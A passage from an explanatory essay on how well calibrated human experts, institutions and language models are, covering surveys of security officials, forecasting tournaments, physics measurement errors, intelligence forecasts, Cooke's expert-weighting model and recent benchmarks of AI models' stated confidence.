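Friedman compared the officials with 775 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who took the same survey as one National War College class. He also gives figures for the Good Judgment Project. The table shows how often statements were true or predicted events happened.

| Stated probability | Security officials | Lay respondents | Good Judgment Project |
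|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

On questions about the officials' own profession, the officials were about as overconfident as the public. The officials' figures cover every class, while the lay respondents answered only one class's questions, so the seven-point difference in the bottom row may not mean much. The comparison with the Good Judgment Project is less fair, because its volunteers answered different questions, could do research and could revise their answers.

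Friedman didn't draw the statements at random from a defined set, so trick questions could have made the officials look worse. But the lay respondents were given the same kind of statements, so trick questions can't easily explain why the officials did no better than the lay respondents.

Another possibility is that people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Friedman tested this by giving some officials a statement and others its reverse. For example, one group estimated the probability that the terrorist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other estimated the probability that ISIS had killed more. The two groups' average probabilities should add up to about 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%.

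Officials did lean toward "true", but that explains only a small part of their overconfidence. Their 90% answers were 33 points too high and their 10% answers were 22 points too low. A general lean toward "true" widens the first gap and narrows the second, so averaging the two roughly removes its effect and leaves about 28 points of overconfidence.

Friedman had some of the officials answer with standard phrases from US intelligence reports instead of numbers. Statements they called "almost certain" were still false 32% of the time, so their overconfidence wasn't simply due to being unused to numbers. The officials were even more overconfident about the future than about facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

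### Two minutes of reading

Friedman also randomly chose some officials to read a briefing before the survey. They read that earlier participants had been overconfident and saw those participants' calibration curve. They also read that almost all of the earlier participants would have scored better with less certainty. Officials spent about two minutes on the briefing.

Those who read the briefing had an average Brier score of 0.274, compared with 0.291 for those who didn't. Almost all the improvement came from greater caution. The average distance between their answers and 50% fell from 28 points to 23.

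Friedman's briefing showed officials how often other officials had been right at each level of confidence, which the feedback in the trials with doctors did not do. The two-minute briefing taught them nothing about defense spending or terrorism, so calibration can evidently change without new knowledge of the subject.

Always answering 50% would have earned a score of 0.25, and the average official who read the briefing still did worse than that. The briefing closed only about 40% of the gap between the untrained officials' score and 0.25. Officials took the survey only once, so we don't know how long the effect lasted. Advice to be less certain would also make people who were already well calibrated underconfident, and it doesn't help people tell which of their beliefs are wrong.

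The survey measured quick intuitions. Officials were told not to look anything up, and they had less reason to think hard than they would before a real decision. Friedman replies that first impressions influence later analysis and that leaders often decide under time pressure. Even so, an official's guess in a classroom is very different from an intelligence report that analysts have researched and colleagues have reviewed. Canadian reports of that kind have been underconfident.

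### Superforecasters against specialists

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allowed a more direct comparison between forecasting skill and subject knowledge. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known.

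The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

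So specialists could match people chosen for their forecasting records, and both groups knew much more than the public. But their equal accuracy doesn't show that they were equally well calibrated. The specialists may have known more about their subjects but lost that advantage through overconfidence, or the two groups may have been alike in both knowledge and calibration.

Their errors on particular subjects were different:

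| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (it did) | 2.3% chance | 8.6% chance |
| AI's actual results on four mathematics and language tests, including the Olympiad | 9.7% chance on average | 24.6% chance on average |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 (actual: $7.50 per kg) | $4.50 | $3.50 |
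| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 (actual: 0.01 million tonnes) | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes |

Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology. The specialists may have understood AI better, but the same pattern would appear if specialists generally expect a lot from the technology they work on.

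A single surprise is weak evidence of miscalibration. Four in the same direction would usually be stronger evidence, but one unexpectedly good generation of models could raise the scores on all four AI questions together, so these are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, AI systems have since come close to the accuracy of top human forecasters.

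The typical member of either group did no better than a rule that nothing would change or a rule that recent trends would continue. It was easy to do well with these rules because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. The participants' combined forecasts were much more accurate than their individual ones.

The tournament's organizers had hoped that the short-term questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. But participants who did well on them had much the same views about the risks by 2100 as those who did badly, so the short-term results didn't favor either side of the argument about long-term risk. In Tetlock's study, experts who were well calibrated in the short term tended to be better calibrated in the long term, with a correlation of 0.53, so a good short-term record may still be some reason to trust a forecaster.

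## Institutions and expert panels

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the participants' combined forecasts were much more accurate than the typical participant's. Organizations routinely combine judgments. They can also keep records of their past errors and have colleagues check a forecast before release, which people forecasting alone rarely do. These practices should make an organization better calibrated than its members, but organizations' track records are very uneven.

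### Error bars in physics

Physicists publish a standard uncertainty with each measurement. If their errors are normally distributed, the true value should lie within two standard uncertainties of the result about 95% of the time, and later measurements show whether it did.

*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, reprinted from 1986) describes Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the charge of the electron. Fifteen years later it turned out to be off by three standard deviations, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Agreement between teams doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Six measurements of one quantity in particle physics agreed reasonably well until 1973, but more accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

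Striking cases like these could be rare, so *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) examined 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. It compared every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference by their combined uncertainty, which doesn't require knowing the true value.

| Measurements | Pairs more than 2 uncertainties apart | Pairs more than 5 uncertainties apart |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with normal errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
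| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Laboratories comparing results | 35% | 12% |

The last row covers studies in which several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing one another's results or what value to expect. Physicists measuring a constant usually know roughly what to expect. Bailey found that physics results published close together agree better than results published years apart, probably because of expectations or shared methods. The other physics figures may therefore understate the problem.

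One cause is the way scientists estimate their errors. Youden (1961), in *Systematic errors in physical constants*, notes that laboratories often estimate their error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Repeating a measurement can't reveal an error that affects every repetition in the same way. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider, no one realized that electric current leaking from a local railway line was disturbing the accelerator's magnetic field.

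Better measurements haven't solved this. The stated uncertainty of the physical constants halves about every seven or eight years, yet large disagreements are no rarer among measurements made since 2000. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, found the same pattern for the lifetime of the neutron. Physicists' errors shrank over the decades, but not relative to the uncertainties they stated, like those of the expert in the interval model who halves both the errors and the ranges and keeps the same hit rate.

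The most experienced laboratories did better. Bailey looked separately at the six national laboratories that had reported the most measurements of physical standards, such as length and mass. His fitted curves imply that about 5% of their pairs were more than two uncertainties apart, almost exactly as many as there should be, compared with about 12% for all laboratories in these comparisons. But when the same six did chemical analyses, such as measuring the mercury in salmon, the figure was about 28%, against 35% for all laboratories. Chemical samples like fish probably contain more unforeseen sources of error than metal weights do. So an institution can be very well calibrated on one kind of work and badly overconfident on another.

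Expert panels also recommend official values for the constants after weighing all available measurements. Between 1963 and 1969, the recommended value of the inverse fine-structure constant fell by 20 parts per million, although the uncertainty stated in 1963 was only 4.6 parts per million. The panels had thrown out the wrong data. The changes between 1986 and 1998 were much more reasonable, and almost all were smaller than twice the uncertainty stated in 1986.

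### Projections and past errors

The US Energy Information Administration's Annual Energy Outlook gives a main projection and several alternative scenarios for quantities such as oil prices and electricity sales. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, checked 18 of these quantities in the outlooks from 2003 to 2014. On average, only 14% of the actual values fell between the lowest and highest scenarios.

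The agency attaches no probability to that range, so the range can't strictly be miscalibrated. But Kaack and colleagues warn that readers can easily misinterpret scenarios, and a company planning a power station may well assume that the future will fall between the highest and lowest.

Shlyakhter found the same problem in earlier outlooks. He assumed the range between the low and high projections was meant to have a 68% chance of containing the true value, which makes half its width one standard deviation. The agency's 1987 projections for 1990 were somewhat more accurate than those it made in 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so large misses relative to the range were about as common. Shlyakhter left out the roughly one quarter of sectors where the projection missed by more than 100 standard deviations. The United Nations' 1972 population projections for 1985 also had far too many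 large misses, even for industrialized countries with good data.

Organizations can fix much of this by using their own records. Kaack and colleagues kept the agency's main projection but replaced the scenarios with a normal distribution as wide as the agency's past errors. This gave much better continuous ranked probability scores on later data. Adjusting the projection for the average direction of past errors usually made it worse, so the agency's record was a good guide to the size of its future errors but not their direction.

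The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, uses a similar method. David Reifschneider and Peter Tulip, two economists who helped develop it, describe how the Fed sets a range around its officials' median forecast, extending it in each direction by the typical size of forecasters' errors over the previous 20 years. The range should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. The executives in the CFO surveys could have based their ranges on past returns in the same way.

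The method's weakness is that the past 20 years may have been unusually calm. In late 2007, most Fed officials expected unemployment to be just under 5% at the end of 2010. It was above 9%, an error several times the typical size. Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) report that estimates of uncertainty about growth, unemployment and interest rates had grown considerably since the financial crisis. They still consider the ranges a reasonable approximation, except when interest rates are close to zero and can't fall much further.

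The Bank of England has published its inflation forecasts as fan charts since 1996, with shaded bands that together should contain the outcome 90% of the time. Unlike the Fed's ranges, the bands also reflect the Bank's policymakers' judgment about current risks. The economist Kenneth Wallis found in 2004 that the early bands were too wide for inflation a year ahead. But in October 2022, inflation reached 11.1%, far above every band in the charts published a year earlier. In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended that it drop fan charts.

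The Bank's forecasts overlap, as the CFOs' did, so a single shock can cause a long run of misses. Such a run is therefore not enough to show that the Bank went from underconfident to overconfident.

### Intelligence reports

Intelligence agencies make many separate forecasts, so their calibration is easier to measure if someone records the probabilities. A Canadian government unit recorded them, and Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 of its forecasts, made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. In one, an analyst judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months, which the unit recorded as a 10% chance.

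The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074 (0.240 uncertainty − 0.182 resolution + 0.016 reliability). On average, they were underconfident by about 8 percentage points. By contrast, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* found that security officials were heavily overconfident when they answered survey questions individually.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the Canadian analysts chose what to forecast and some of the questions were probably easy. A Policy Options article about the study concedes that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. Untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study roughly followed a simple rule that gives about 84% confidence when accuracy is 94%. That is 10 points of underconfidence, slightly more than the analysts showed.

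But the rule also implies that the analysts should have been less underconfident on harder questions. They were more underconfident, so something other than easy questions must have made them cautious. Median underconfidence was about 11 points for forecasts that experts rated harder and 4 points for those they rated easier. It was also greater on subjects that mattered more to policymakers.

Senior analysts, most of whom had more than four years in the unit, were better than junior ones at telling what would happen from what would not. Given one event that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 95% of the time, and a junior analyst about 91%. But both groups were underconfident to a similar degree, so experience seems to have improved discrimination without improving calibration.

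The Canadian figures leave out about a fifth of the forecasts that gave numerical probabilities, because their outcomes were ambiguous. Including these with partial scores raises the Brier score only to 0.090, so the exclusions don't explain the good result.

American agencies have a more mixed record. Miller (2021) studied close to 200 US assessments from 1957 to 1966 of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Nearly 80% of the testable ones were correct, but the early assessments were highly inaccurate and the later ones highly accurate. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from early failures. Analysts in the late 1950s were wrong so often that they must have been overconfident, unless they worded their assessments very tentatively. Greater accuracy alone would have reduced that overconfidence.

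*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared 99 forecasts from 41 US intelligence reports with a prediction market open to staff across the intelligence agencies. The reports gave no numbers, so experienced analysts read them and supplied probabilities. Those probabilities erred in both directions, but it is hard to tell whether the errors came from the forecasts or from the analysts' reading of them. If a writer uses "may" to mean 60% and a reader takes it as 30%, the writer could be perfectly calibrated and still appear miscalibrated.

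### Caution and blame

Mandel and Barnes think that the Canadian analysts were cautious because they were accountable for their forecasts. A manager reviewed each one and had the final say, and analysts usually consulted other experts and officials while drafting. Tetlock's experts, by contrast, knew that researchers would analyze their forecasts anonymously and in bulk, so they faced no consequences for a bad one.

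Review can improve a forecast by bringing in new evidence and exposing weak arguments, but it can also make people protect themselves. A confident forecast that fails may lead to an inquiry, while few people remember a hesitant one that came true. An analyst who believes there is a 95% chance that a ceasefire will collapse may prefer to write 75%, especially if ministers are paying attention. This would explain why underconfidence was greatest on important subjects.

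The analysts rarely gave a probability between 40% and 60%, however, even though a forecast close to 50% would be the safest if avoiding blame were all that mattered. They were willing to say whether an event was likely, and were cautious only about how sure they were. Mandel and Barnes describe this as a professional norm of being informative without overstating the case. They also argue that overconfidence usually does more harm than underconfidence in intelligence work, so some caution may be deliberate.

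Accountability doesn't always make forecasts more cautious. Tetlock and Mellers have described how agencies blamed for missing a threat become more willing to raise the alarm, and then less willing after they are blamed for a false alarm. Their estimates of a threat's probability therefore rise or fall with the latest scandal. In physics, careful checking by authors, editors and referees can suppress results that disagree with earlier ones, which makes a field look more certain than it should.

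### Why averages are too cautious

Some of an organization's caution may come from combining opinions. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two analysts each have a source that is right 80% of the time. The sources make their mistakes independently. Each analyst says 80% when their source points to the event and 20% when it doesn't, so both are perfectly calibrated. Their manager reports the average of their two estimates.

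| The two forecasts | Cases in 100 | Average | How often the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 34 | 80% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 32 | 50% | 50% |
| 20% and 20% | 34 | 20% | 6% |

When the event is going to happen, both sources point to it 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. When it isn't, both wrongly point to it 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. So if both analysts say 80%, the odds are 64 to 4 in favor of the event, which is a probability of 94%. Each analyst is only 80% sure because each has one source. The average doesn't account for the additional evidence from the second source.

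The manager's averaged forecasts have a lower Brier score (0.13) than either analyst's (0.16), so they are more accurate, but they are worse calibrated. Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is never calibrated.

The usual correction pushes the average toward 0% or 100%. Mandel and Barnes used this formula on the Canadian forecasts, where f is the original forecast and a sets how strong the push is:

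New forecast = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

When a is 1, the forecast stays the same. In the example of the two analysts, a = 2 gives exactly the right probabilities. It turns 80% into 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%, turns 20% into 6% and leaves 50% unchanged. The Brier score falls from 0.13 to 0.12.

For the Canadian forecasts, the best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into 92% and 90% into 99%. It reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. Mandel and Barnes chose and tested this value on the same forecasts, so the improvement would probably be somewhat smaller on new ones. They also tried a version limited to the unit's existing scale, which has no step between 90% and 100%, so forecasts of 90% became 100%. That works well on average, but analysts would be telling ministers that some events are certain when they are only very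 likely.

How far to push an average forecast toward 0% or 100% depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. If two analysts who both forecast 80% had relied on the same source, their forecasts would contain no more evidence than one, and raising the average to 94% would make it badly overconfident. Forecasts from people who have already shared what they know, like the superforecasters in their teams, therefore need less adjustment than forecasts from strangers. Mandel and Barnes accordingly advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. They add that policymakers may already have learned to read a cautious agency's "likely" as "almost certain", and would then adjust the corrected forecasts again.

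Averaging can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the two analysts each say 90% or 10% instead of 80% or 20%, although their sources are still right only 80% of the time. Each analyst is overconfident by 10 points. But when both say 90%, the event happens 94% of the time, so their average is slightly underconfident. An organization can therefore produce fairly well-calibrated forecasts even if none of its members is well calibrated.

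### Cooke's classical model

Decision makers often need estimates where there is no record of past forecasts, such as how likely a volcano is to erupt or how fast an ice sheet will melt. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method known as the classical model, which tests experts first and then weights their answers by the results.

Each expert answers the questions that matter and also a set of test questions from the same field, often about ten. The organizers know the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. The first and last form a 90% range.

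If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values should fall below the range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The organizers count how many actually do. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this far from the ideal by bad luck. If N is the number of test questions, pᵢ are the four ideal shares and sᵢ are the actual ones, they calculate

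2N × the sum of sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and look up how often a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least that large. Here are four hypothetical experts who each answered ten test questions:

| Expert | Below range | Lower part | Upper part | Above range | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| F | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.31 |
| G | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 |
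| H | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

G's ranges contained only half of the true values, while H's contained all of them. These hit rates don't show that H's middle figure was too low every time, which would almost never happen by chance.

The information score measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with an even spread over all the plausible values. Halving the width of every range raises the score by about 0.6. The score prevents experts from doing well just by giving very wide ranges.

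The panel's answer is a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.05 and information scores of 1.0 for E and 1.5 for F, their weights are 0.83 and 0.47, so E counts for 64% of the panel's answer and F for 36%, while G and H get zero weight. Even without the cutoff, G would have little influence, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, while information scores usually differ much less.

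Abigail Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies carried out between 2006 and 2015, with about 320 experts. Roughly seven in ten experts failed the test, with calibration scores below 0.05, whereas only about one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts would score that low. The test is also fairly lenient, so we can't assume that all the experts who passed were well calibrated. Expert F passes easily, although only seven of F's ten "90%" ranges contained the true value.

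Choosing the best performers also rewards luck, and critics have objected that the method looks good partly because its supporters judged it on the same questions they used to set the weights. In 2017, Colson and Cooke responded by using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the results. The weighted panel beat a panel with equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on a measure that multiplies calibration by information. It did so because its answers were about twice as informative, even though its calibration score was lower.

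A panel that weights its members equally can be reasonably well calibrated even when most of them are not. When overconfident experts disagree, their narrow ranges lie in different places, and combining them gives a wide distribution that is more likely to contain the truth. Combining ranges doesn't help when the experts all make the same mistake, like the physicists whose six results agreed until 1973.

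### Reputation and performance

Most committees choose experts for their qualifications, long experience and the respect of their colleagues, without testing them. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, examined whether such people give better answers. At a series of workshops, they asked experts to predict their own and their colleagues' performance on sets of questions, then compared the predictions with the results.

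The experts in *Expert Status and Performance* agreed closely about which of them were good. Their ratings of their own expertise correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of it, and at 0.67 or higher in each of the five groups. But these ratings were a poor guide to performance, and years of experience and number of publications didn't reliably identify the better performers either.

Experience can help, since the senior Canadian analysts discriminated better than their junior colleagues. Those analysts had spent years making the same kind of forecast that Mandel and Barnes scored, whereas a scientist can publish for decades without ever having to estimate an unknown quantity and find out how far off they were. High status could even do harm in a meeting, because the person everyone regards as the leading expert usually shares that view and may talk the others out of a disagreement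 that would have widened the panel's range. Burgman and colleagues recommend that organizations consult broad groups, ask questions in a structured way and give experts feedback on their answers.

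## How well calibrated current language models are

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Their calibration is much easier to measure than a doctor's or an expert panel's, because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions in a day.

### Two kinds of confidence

The simplest way to find out how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a percentage, which is called its stated confidence. The other way is to look at the probabilities behind the answer. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, for example, a researcher can look up the probability the model gave to the token "B".

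A model's token probabilities and its stated confidence can disagree. A model might give "B" a probability of 60% and then write that it is 95% sure, because the "95" is also generated text. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that stated confidence may be learned rhetoric rather than a report of internal uncertainty. But companies often hide their best models' token probabilities, so most recent comparisons use stated confidence, which is also what users see.

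A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually chooses tokens partly at random. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, therefore separate the chance that a particular answer is right from how often the model would get the question right. Suppose a model answers a question correctly on 70% of attempts and gives 70% as its confidence every time. Its confidence exactly matches its accuracy on that question, but its Brier score still averages 0.21, entirely because its answers vary. Most studies, including those below, test confidence in particular answers.

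### Fifteen models and one volunteer

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions that were new and kept private, so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, a quarter were calculations, and a quarter asked for a specific word from a well-known book. The rest asked for practically unknowable facts, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and gave a probability that each answer was right. A human volunteer also answered all 200, with internet access and one minute per question.

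The table shows some of the results. Expected calibration error is a common measure in AI research. To calculate it, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The last column is the Brier score each model would have got by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, which equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

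| | Accuracy | Brier score | Expected calibration error | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 6.9 points | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 8.6 points | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 5.3 points | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 6.7 points | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 14.1 points | 0.190 |
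| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 11.0 points | 0.207 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 12.4 points | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 34.4 points | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. But they rank calibration by Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, and on that measure Gemini and Claude Opus 4.6 tied at 0.103. The tie is itself some evidence for their conclusion. Claude got fewer answers right, so it must have made up the difference by attaching better probabilities to them. It also had a lower calibration error than Gemini, although the gap was small compared with how much Gemini's error varied between runs.

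They also report that five models scored worse than calibrated guessing, which means picking one of four options at random and stating 25% every time, for an expected Brier score of 0.1875. The comparison is unfair to models that do better than chance. The Brier score here covers only the chosen answer, and a random guess is usually wrong, so a low stated probability scores well. Claude Opus 4.1 was right 67% of the time. If it had stated 67% every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated overall but scored 0.220, also worse than guessing. Its actual score of 0.191 was better than that. Of the five models, only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored much worse than it would have by always stating its own accuracy. Nearly all its stated probabilities were either around 25% or above 80%, and they had little to do with whether it was right.

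Larger models usually had better Brier scores than smaller ones from the same company and generation, although GPT-5 scored worse than its two smaller versions when it was set to do little reasoning before answering. Some of the larger models' advantage came from greater accuracy rather than better calibration. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a better Brier score than the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 but a higher calibration error.

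The volunteer had the lowest calibration error. But one person can't represent people in general, and with 200 questions, small differences in calibration error mean little. If a perfectly calibrated model's answers fell evenly into five groups and about 75% of each were right, chance alone would produce an error of about five points.

### Medical questions

In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 medical exam questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they asked the model to rate its certainty from 0 to 100.

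| | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 6.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 9.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 9.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 12.7 points |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 9.2 points |

Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth in calibration because it was overconfident. The ranking exaggerates the difference, since only 0.3 points separated third place from fifth. However, Gemini's calibration error was more than three points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's, even though Gemini was right slightly more often.

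Within the GPT-5 family, the largest model was better calibrated than the two smaller ones, which were about equally well calibrated although one was four points more accurate.

Boie and colleagues calculated the error separately for each specialty, using 100 questions each, and then averaged the results. With so few questions, chance adds a few points to the error, so much of Claude's 6.0 could be noise. Models may also use the scale differently. The instructions defined only the endpoints, with 0 as definitely uncertain and 100 as definitely certain, so a rating of 90 didn't necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. The doctors' ratings in Meyer and colleagues' study had the same problem.

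Calibration also varied by subject. Averaged over the six models, the calibration error was 4.1 points for questions about skin and 14.1 for social and preventive medicine. These were also the specialties with the highest and lowest accuracy, so the hard-easy effect could explain the difference.

### Why larger models look better calibrated

If a model's confidence hardly changes, its calibration improves as it gets more answers right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports this pattern in 11 models small enough to run on a laptop. The largest had 28 times as many parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as the smallest. The models answered school science questions and questions designed to tempt people into common misconceptions.

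The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets of questions. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model got 34% of the science questions right and had a calibration error of 50 points, while the largest got 92% right and had an error of 2 points.

If the smallest model was overconfident at every level, these figures imply that average confidence rose by at most about ten points while accuracy rose by 58. That is less than two points of confidence for every ten points of accuracy, compared with about four among the untrained people in Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's 1980 study. There is little sign that the large model had learned much about the limits of its knowledge, although it had learned more science.

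Gemma 3 12B got 89% of the science questions right, but its confidence was barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers were picked at random, the right one would have the higher confidence only about 51% of the time, counting ties as half. Chance would give 50%. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, the figure was about 66%.

One advantage of small models is that recalibration can fix most of their calibration error. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, it cut the error on science questions from 50 points to 2. But the recalibrated model would give a confidence of about 34% for almost every answer, like forecaster A in the first section, whose forecasts were calibrated but useless. Shen also calculated when a user could safely let a model answer without human review. Only three of the 22 combinations of model and question set had a confidence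 threshold above which the error rate was, with 95% confidence, no more than 20%.

These are older models, and none is close to the best available. Their results show that the apparent effect of size on calibration can be due entirely to differences in accuracy, but larger systems may behave differently.

Token probabilities give similar results for discrimination. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) had five models judge whether their own answers were correct, and measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens for each verdict. On questions from academic subjects, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right about 63% of the time and the small Ministral 3B about 35%. With the best of nine methods for each model, GPT-4.1 gave higher confidence to a right answer than to a wrong one 62% of the time, compared with 72% for Ministral.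 On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 71% for GPT-4.1 and 62% for Ministral.

Kapikiran and colleagues call this measure "Calibration-AUC" and conclude that calibration doesn't depend on size. But the measure would stay the same if a model subtracted 20 points from every probability, so it measures discrimination (how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones), not whether the probabilities are right. They also chose each model's best method using the same questions they scored it on, which favors methods that did well by luck. The result still suggests that knowing more doesn't automatically make a model better at discrimination.

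### The same model on different tasks

Two studies from the second half of 2026 tested some of the same models on very different tasks. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on whether each of 198 portraits was a real photograph or AI-generated. Most of the 14 models tested in June were overconfident. The worst was Llama 4 Maverick, which was 88% confident on average but 58% accurate. Five models released in July were much better calibrated, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident by only 0.1 percentage points.

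The full title says that the models have not overtaken people in calibration, using the word to mean having no general leaning toward answering "real" or "AI". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, for example, identified every AI portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as AI. The study has no comparable measure of people's confidence in each judgment, so it can't show whether people or models gave better probabilities.

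GPT-5.6-sol's probabilities were much worse in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026). Six models answered 41 questions about finance and insurance by searching folders of documents. The folder held only the documents they needed in one condition, and also held many irrelevant ones in the other. Some of the models also took a simple quiz on reading charts. The table combines the two studies. Its average confidence figures for the document tasks come from Sánchez's results for each confidence band.

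| Task | GPT-5.6-sol: confidence | GPT-5.6-sol: correct | Fable 5: confidence | Fable 5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 97.9% | 97.1% | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Spotting AI portraits | 92.9% | 92.8% | 82.9% | 88.6% |
| Documents, only relevant ones | 98.5% | 82.9% | 91.8% | 89.4% |
| Documents, with irrelevant ones | 97.7% | 78.9% | 88.2% | 80.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol was about 98% confident on both the charts and the documents, but it was right 97% of the time on the charts and about 80% of the time on the documents. Testing it only on charts and portraits would make it look almost perfectly calibrated and miss that it was badly overconfident on documents.

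Fable 5's confidence didn't follow its accuracy across tasks either. It was more accurate on the charts than when it had only the relevant documents, but slightly less confident. It was underconfident by about eight percentage points on the charts and overconfident by about eight when irrelevant documents were mixed in. Within the document tasks, though, it was better than GPT-5.6-sol at varying its confidence. With only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90%.

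The document results are uncertain. They come from only 41 questions, each asked three times, so chance could move a model's accuracy by about 12 points either way. The automatic grader also rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million". Accepting such variants changed 46 of nearly 1,500 answers from wrong to right, which raised accuracy by about three points on average. That is too little to explain a gap of 16 points unless the grader wrongly rejected far more of GPT-5.6-sol's answers than of the other models'.

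None of the models declined to answer, but declining earned no credit under the scoring. They gave 72% of their wrong answers with at least 80% confidence. Under provisional corrected grading, the figure was about 50%.

### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

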